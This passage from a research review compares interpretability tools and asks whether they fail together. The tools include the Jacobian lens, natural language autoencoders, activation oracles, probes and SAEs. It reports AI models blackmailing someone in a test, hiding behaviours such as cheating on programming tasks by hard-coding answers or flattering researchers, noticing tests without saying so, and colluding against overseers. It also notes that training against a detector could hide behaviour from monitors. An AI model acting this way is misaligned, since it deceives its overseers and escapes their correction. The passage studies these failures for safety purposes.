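A swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in the naming task, or if the new answer was the most likely one in the questions. The J-space component held only 6–7% of a concept's variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the questions. When the researchers swapped the remainder and also held the relevant J-space strengths at their normal values, the success rate on the questions fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space at later layers.

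This result makes reconstruction scores harder to interpret. An NLA or SAE that explains 70% of the variance leaves 30% unexplained, which is more than enough to contain the entire J-space.

### What the lens leaves out

The model also uses information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage wrapped at a fixed width, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A researcher who relied on the lens would plausibly miss something like the curve that tracks line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

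Similarly, removing the ten strongest token directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in one of the invited responses, note that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a token while "sheepdog" has none. They also warn that the lens selects directions for their effect on future words, so we should expect them to have unusually wide influence. This selection alone does not explain why changing "spider" to "ant" produces the right number of legs, and Butlin and colleagues do not consider the finding trivial.

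Neel Nanda, who had found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly, repeated parts of the study with two colleagues on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The lens again showed intermediate steps in tasks involving several languages or misspelled words, and swapping those steps in the multilingual task had a causal effect. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

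On factual questions, swapping in the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Some swaps of the intermediate step may therefore have worked for a simpler reason: the direction for France may be similar enough to the one for Paris that swapping the country partly swaps the capital. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, swaps of the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against that explanation for this model.

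Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results roughly as the study describes, but doubts some of the interventions on longer outputs. In one, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a test that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. The removal might have worked partly by stopping the model from writing those words, since what it writes affects its later reasoning.

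### Activation oracles and the price of a learned reader

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. Its training requires examples with known answers. In one example, an assistant had earlier received an instruction to bring quantum mechanics into its next reply, so the correct answer had to mention that topic.

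Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles, some starting from an NLA's verbalizer. Simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a basic training recipe with one narrow dataset, so better oracles may make fewer mistakes. But a question always suggests possible answers, which makes it easier for an oracle to guess, while an NLA gets no such hint.

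| Method | Linear representation | Sparse features | Locality | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | Required | Not needed to rank words; required to define the J-space | Not needed | Concepts that match single tokens |
| NLA | Not needed to read an activation; roughly required for steering with edited text | Not needed | Not needed | An accurate verbalizer and a reconstructor that does not reward its inventions |
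| Activation oracle | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Reliable answers to questions unlike those in training |

Although none of the three needs locality, each normally reads one layer at one position and so could miss information spread over several.

The lens needs linearity because it applies the same matrix in every context. Othello shows what can go wrong. As before, $m$ stands for a disc's owner and $t$ for the side to move, each 1 or −1, and the disc is black when they are equal. Imagine a model that stores both and has to name the disc's colour, with a score for "black" of $mt$. The derivatives are

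$$\frac{\partial (mt)}{\partial m} = t, \qquad \frac{\partial (mt)}{\partial t} = m$$

If $t$ and $m$ are each positive and negative equally often, both derivatives average to zero. The lens then has no direction for "black", even though the model outputs the correct colour every time.

A verbalizer could combine $m$ and $t$ and write "the disc is black". But it could do this even if the network being studied never worked out the colour. The nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT apparently combined the two in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer might infer information the activation doesn't encode. A linear probe is much less able to do this, so giving up linearity means trusting a large network whose own reasoning nobody can inspect.

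Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tried the oracle lens as a compromise. One network generates ten short phrases for an activation, and a second turns each phrase into a direction. A sum of these directions, with no negative strengths, must approximate the activation. The second network stays fixed while the first learns, so it cannot adapt to false phrases from the first. The researchers suspect that this makes false descriptions less likely than in an NLA, though they have not shown it. Any such protection depends on assuming linearity and sparsity again. The oracle lens explained 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight.

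### Checking a description without a decomposition

An NLA might describe a nonlinearly stored concept that every linear method, including the Jacobian lens, had missed, and so provide evidence that those methods could not. But the NLA would also disagree with the linear methods if it had made the concept up.

Agreement between the lens and NLAs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nanda expects them to agree, partly because both rely on the structure of the model's token vectors. Both also depend on what a model can put into words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other interpretability methods can detect it.

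One way to check a description is to change the prompt and predict how the description should change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests. The share of transcripts with such signs stayed the same or fell on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, both of them conversations about designing tests. These results support comparisons between prompts, but they don't show how strongly the model suspected a test in any single case.

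It is also useful to compare NLA descriptions with the predictions of a language model that reads only the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that such a model would probably do well on all the tasks they used to measure how informative the descriptions were. A description adds something if it predicts the studied model's behaviour better than the prompt alone does. Researchers could also move whole activations between prompts whose descriptions differ in one respect, such as the planned rhyme, and see whether the output changes to match. The activations would differ in many other ways too, so researchers would need many pairs in which those other differences varied.

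The most informative test for the model with the hidden motive would be to train a new verbalizer from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was not trained on the invented documents, then give it activations from the altered model. If the new verbalizer still described a model exploiting known biases in reward models, that description could not have come from the verbalizer's own weights. The test looks feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report informally that an NLA trained on one version of a model often works on others.

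## Whether the methods fail together

One method can catch what another misses in a network only if the two do not fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise this problem for AI safety in general. Suppose a developer relies on ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, the same as with a single safeguard.

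### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai judged how seven safety techniques would hold up under seven conditions:

- Cost: the technique costs more, in money or performance, than developers will pay.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models begin to pretend that they share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
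- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs | All except cost and collusion |
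| AI feedback | Another model rates the outputs | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor labels data for a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find directions for concepts and edit activations along them | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
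| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among models, whose combined work trains the next model | Cost, generalisation |

Dung and Mai use representation engineering as their example of interpretability. It fails under different conditions from most of the other techniques, so they consider interpretability an important extra layer. They suggest pairing it with debate, which would leave only generalisation as a shared weakness.

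Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is not fully consistent. They write in the discussion that representation engineering is vulnerable only to deception, but in their table they also mark it as vulnerable to generalisation. Counting shared conditions also doesn't measure how correlated the failures are, since one likely condition can matter more than five unlikely ones. And because a single technique represents all of interpretability, the table can't show whether interpretability methods fail together. Dung and Mai do mention a condition that might make these methods fail together, that important behaviours have no stable internal representation, but their table has no column for it.

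### A false assumption shared by three methods

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a common cause can matter. Three methods each fail 10% of the time. They share an assumption that is false with probability 5%, and when it is false all three fail. For each method's total to come to 10%, its failure rate $q$ when the assumption is true must satisfy

$$0.05 + 0.95\,q = 0.10, \qquad q \approx 0.053$$

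If these remaining failures are independent, the probability that all three methods fail is

$$0.05 + 0.95\,q^3 \approx 0.0501$$

The chance that all three methods fail together is about 5%, fifty times the 0.1% we would get by multiplying their failure rates. Adding a fourth method with the same assumption would leave it at 5%, but adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the others, would lower it to 1.5%. A less reliable method can therefore reduce the chance of joint failure more than a reliable one if the less reliable method doesn't share the assumption.

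The 5% can mean that the assumption is false for one concept in twenty, in which case a test on many concepts would show the methods failing on the same ones. It can also mean that the assumption is true throughout today's models but has a 5% chance of being false in the next generation. A test on today's models would then find only independent failures, even though the methods might fail together on the next generation.

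### Three common causes

The table traces three possible common causes through the methods.

| Method | A concept has a nonlinear code | There is no definite set of sparse features | Computation has no separable parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fails for that concept | Untouched | Untouched for reading a property |
| Steering vector | Fails, except perhaps over short distances | Untouched | Mostly untouched |
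| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Fails for that concept | Fails as an inventory; single latents may still be useful | Untouched |
| Transcoder | Fails for that concept | Fails as an inventory | Can't trace circuits |
| Patching heads and MLPs | Untouched | Untouched | Fails |
| Weight decomposition | Loses precision | Untouched, unless it relies on a sparse code for activations | Fails |
| Jacobian lens | Fails for that concept | Untouched for ranking words | Loses precision |
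| Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles | Untouched for reading | Untouched | Lose precision |
| Patching whole activations | Untouched | Untouched | Loses precision |

A nonlinear code makes more methods fail outright than either of the other causes. In the small copying networks, the clearest observed case, linear probes and linear swaps both failed. The MLP probe failed too, so dropping the assumption of linearity doesn't guarantee success. Concepts that lie on a curve, such as the days of the week, are less of a problem because probes and steering vectors still work for single values. Weight decomposition would probably need many pieces to describe how a network decodes a nonlinear concept, but nobody seems to have tested this.

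If models have no definite set of sparse features, that would mainly affect learned dictionaries. A person chooses the property that a probe detects, so the probe doesn't require a complete list of features to exist. This fits the DeepMind study of harmful requests, in which a linear probe worked well and the SAE lost some of the information the probe used.

If computation had no separable parts, circuit analysis and weight decomposition would both fail, but probes could still detect properties. Methods that describe or move whole activations would become less precise, because they normally handle one activation at a time.

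The methods fall into two groups, those for finding directions and those for finding working parts, and the groups have largely separate weaknesses. An SAE is a poor check on a linear probe when the concern is that a concept is nonlinear. Patching attention heads is a better check, although it tests something different.

It also matters whether researchers would notice a failure. A probe that fails on labelled data scores near chance, so the researcher knows that something is wrong. But an SAE could reconstruct the copying code perfectly without having a latent for the second symbol. One unnoticed failure like this is more dangerous than several visible ones, because it leaves researchers believing that their list of features is complete.

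### Causes outside the three assumptions

Methods can also fail together because researchers run them on the same inputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent try to identify the behaviour using various tools. One model was sceptical of specific proposals to regulate AI. In 16 attempts with each tool, the agent identified this once through ordinary conversation, 8 times when it also had an SAE, and 14 times when it also had an activation oracle.

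Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the five tools that used the model's internals helped find it. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model with this behaviour and 14 of 16 on another.

The inputs are a likely explanation for the shared failure. The SAE, the activation oracle and the logit lens (a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens) all read activations from 50 generic questions. If none of those questions included a claim to work at Anthropic, the activations may have contained no trace of the behaviour, however the model encoded it.

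The tools also shared an investigator agent, so a weak agent could make all of them look bad on the same models. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant. The benchmark counts this as a failure even though the SAE had supplied a useful clue.

The choice of concepts can have a similar effect. Suppose that in the test data every cheerful text is about sport and every gloomy one is about politics. Any method fitted to those data may fail to separate mood from topic. Researchers can check for this by varying how strongly the concepts are correlated, as Mueller and colleagues did.

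Automated scoring is another shared source of error, since language models grade much of this work. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe SAE latents and another test the descriptions, then swapped the models' roles. For the top-ranked latents of a standard SAE on Pythia 1.4B, the average score was 0.551 in one arrangement and 0.669 in the other. Two interpretability methods with the same grader would share whatever biases cause such differences. In a different setting, Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that two language models checking an AI agent's actions for danger were worth only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, while one language model and a set of fixed rules were worth about two.

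### Evidence that fits several explanations

The broadest common cause of failure is that the evidence may fit more than one explanation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, a set of experiments on a network can only narrow the explanations down to a group that all predict the same results.

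A pilot study of 50 papers found that about half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might say that a layer "encodes" a concept when a probe has shown only that the concept can be predicted from the layer's activations. The count depends on how strongly one reads such verbs, so it reflects ambiguous wording as well as weak evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies two versions of the problem. Probes and SAEs mostly suffer from underspecification, where many different models fit the same data. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity. Ablation and circuit discovery mostly suffer from overdetermination, where several parts of the network could each produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to try more varied interventions. Because the remedies differ, fixing one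 problem does not necessarily fix the other.

Madsen and colleagues point to a reason so many methods face this difficulty. Developers train ordinary models only to predict, and researchers then assume that some structure exists and try to recover it. Training a model to use labelled concepts avoids part of the problem, but only in the part of the model that the training constrains.

### Do researchers find only what they look for?

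Beren Millidge's 2023 essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* collects evidence for linear representation, including successful probes, edits along single directions, and models that still work after people average their weights. It also gives a reason to distrust that evidence. People may be able to recognise only linear features, in which case they would miss any others.

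Suppose linear methods have found 30 of the 100 concepts in a network. The other 70 could be linear concepts that nobody has looked for, or nonlinear ones that these methods can't detect. The 30 discoveries wouldn't show which kind they are, even if a probe, a steering vector and an SAE agreed on all 30, because all three methods would miss nonlinear concepts.

One reply, from a commenter on the essay, gives a reason to expect linearity that doesn't depend on what researchers have found. The commenter conjectures, without proof, that superposition favours linear codes because they cope better with interference. Suppose overlap with another feature adds 0.1 to a stored strength. A linear reading is then off by 0.1 whatever the strength. If the network instead reads the square, the error is 0.21 at a strength of 1 and 0.61 at a strength of 3. If so, the assumptions of superposition and linearity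 could fail together, since a network without superposition would have less reason to use linear codes.

Researchers have also looked for nonlinear codes and reported them. Another commenter cites work on erasing concepts from activations, which found that the encodings had nonlinear components. Millidge accepted that representations must be somewhat nonlinear and guessed that they are about 90% linear, though he called the number completely uncalibrated. For Othello, researchers reported a nonlinear code first and found the linear one only after relabelling the discs, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people could see only linear features.

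The best reply is to measure what a linear explanation leaves out, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. One way is to compare the effect of swapping a linear subspace of the activation with the effect of swapping the whole activation. If swapping the whole activation changes 90% of a model's answers and swapping the subspace changes 85%, there is little left for a nonlinear code to explain. If swapping the subspace changes only 20%, most of the relevant information must be outside it. For the days of the week, the two swaps had almost the same effect in the early layers. Researchers can run this test without knowing what the nonlinear code looks like.

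But the researcher has to choose a behaviour to test. In the copying networks, everyone knew that the sequence had to be in the hidden state, so the failure of the linear methods needed explaining. If a method missed a concept that nobody had thought of, nobody would notice. So the selection argument is weak for abilities that a model visibly has, and much stronger for unsupervised searches, such as using an SAE to list whatever a model represents.

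Millidge also warns that using interpretability tools could create the problem. If developers train a model until a linear detector stops finding dangerous behaviour, the training might remove the behaviour or move it into a nonlinear code, where every other linear method could miss it too.

### What researchers have measured

No published work seems to measure how strongly the errors of different interpretability methods correlate on the same model and inputs. The review by Barez and colleagues recommends five criteria for evaluating a method, including completeness and stability, but applies them to one method at a time.

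Kantamneni and colleagues came closer by testing whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's toolkit improved results. But their procedure picks one method for each task and doesn't combine predictions. If two methods are each right on 90% of inputs and never wrong on the same one, picking either gives 90% accuracy, even though they disagree on every input that one of them gets wrong. So a lack of improvement in this test doesn't show that the methods make the same mistakes.

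Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method just before the model began to reason. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

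| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The puzzles are not a fair test, because the first word of the prompt almost gives away the answer. On the Triggers prompts, all three methods performed close to chance. On EvalAwareBench the probe failed while the oracle did fairly well, but on real conversations the probe did much better than the oracle. The probe and the lens did not always fail together either, even though both assume linearity.

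The joint failure on Triggers may not be due to a nonlinear code. The symbol appeared in only about 5% of the answers to these prompts, and the model may not have recognised the test by the point where the researchers read its activations. The averages also don't show whether two methods misjudged the same prompts, so comparing the prompt-by-prompt scores for this model would be a good place to start.

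Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did measure correlation, but between models. They trained linear probes to judge whether statements were true in 15 language models and compared the errors for each pair of models. If two probes accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both accept the same false statement is

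$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The average correlation was 0.28 for one common type of probe and 0.25 for the models' own answers, a difference small enough to be noise. So reading the models' internals did not make errors more independent. The correlation between any two of the three imaginary methods above is higher, at 0.47. Two different methods on one model could be more correlated than Gorbett and colleagues' probes because both read the same activations, or less correlated because they work differently.

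A correlation of zero can also be misleading. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined an SAE-based monitor with a hand-written rule and reported that the SAE's false alarms were uncorrelated with the rule's failures. But the rule never raised a false alarm, so there was nothing for the SAE's false alarms to correlate with.

### An experiment to measure joint failure

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a precedent from software engineering. Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

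A similar experiment on interpretability methods would need a question that every method can be used to answer, since a probe detects a property while a circuit describes a mechanism. A researcher could use each method to predict whether a particular change to the prompt will change the model's answer, then make the change and see which predictions were wrong. This would also not require a language model as grader.

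The researcher should choose the concepts without using any of the methods and fit each method on different data. When Gorbett and colleagues fitted one type of probe on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.043, so some of the correlation had come from the shared training set.

If three methods each fail on 10% of prompts, all three would fail together on about one prompt in 1,000 if their errors were independent, and on about 50 under the imaginary common cause. The correlation between each pair of methods' errors is harder to interpret because its maximum depends on the error rates. If one method fails 10% of the time and another 5%, the correlation is only 0.69 even when the better method fails only where the worse one does. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also divide the correlation by its maximum.

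Hard prompts would make any two methods fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards against harmful requests. No pair, including two probes on the same network, failed together measurably more than two repetitions of one attack with no safeguard in place. An interpretability study could include a classifier that reads only the prompt. If a probe's errors correlate no more with an SAE's than with this classifier's, difficulty may fully explain why the probe and the SAE fail together. But separating difficulty from a shared mechanism is not easy. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss.

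It would therefore be better to change the suspected cause directly, by training networks in which only one assumption is false and running every method on each. The copying networks with 64 and 1,024 units already provide a pair for linearity. For sparsity, researchers could train two networks on artificial data, one with rare features and the other with features that are nearly always active. For locality, they could compare a weight-sparse transformer with one whose training penalises reliance on any small group of parts, after checking that the second transformer's computation really was spread across many parts. If the table of common causes is right, probes and SAEs should fail together in the first comparison, SAEs should fail without the probes in the second, and circuit analysis and weight decomposition should fail together in the third. Such networks could reveal common causes that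 a study of ordinary models would miss if the assumptions happened to hold in all of them.
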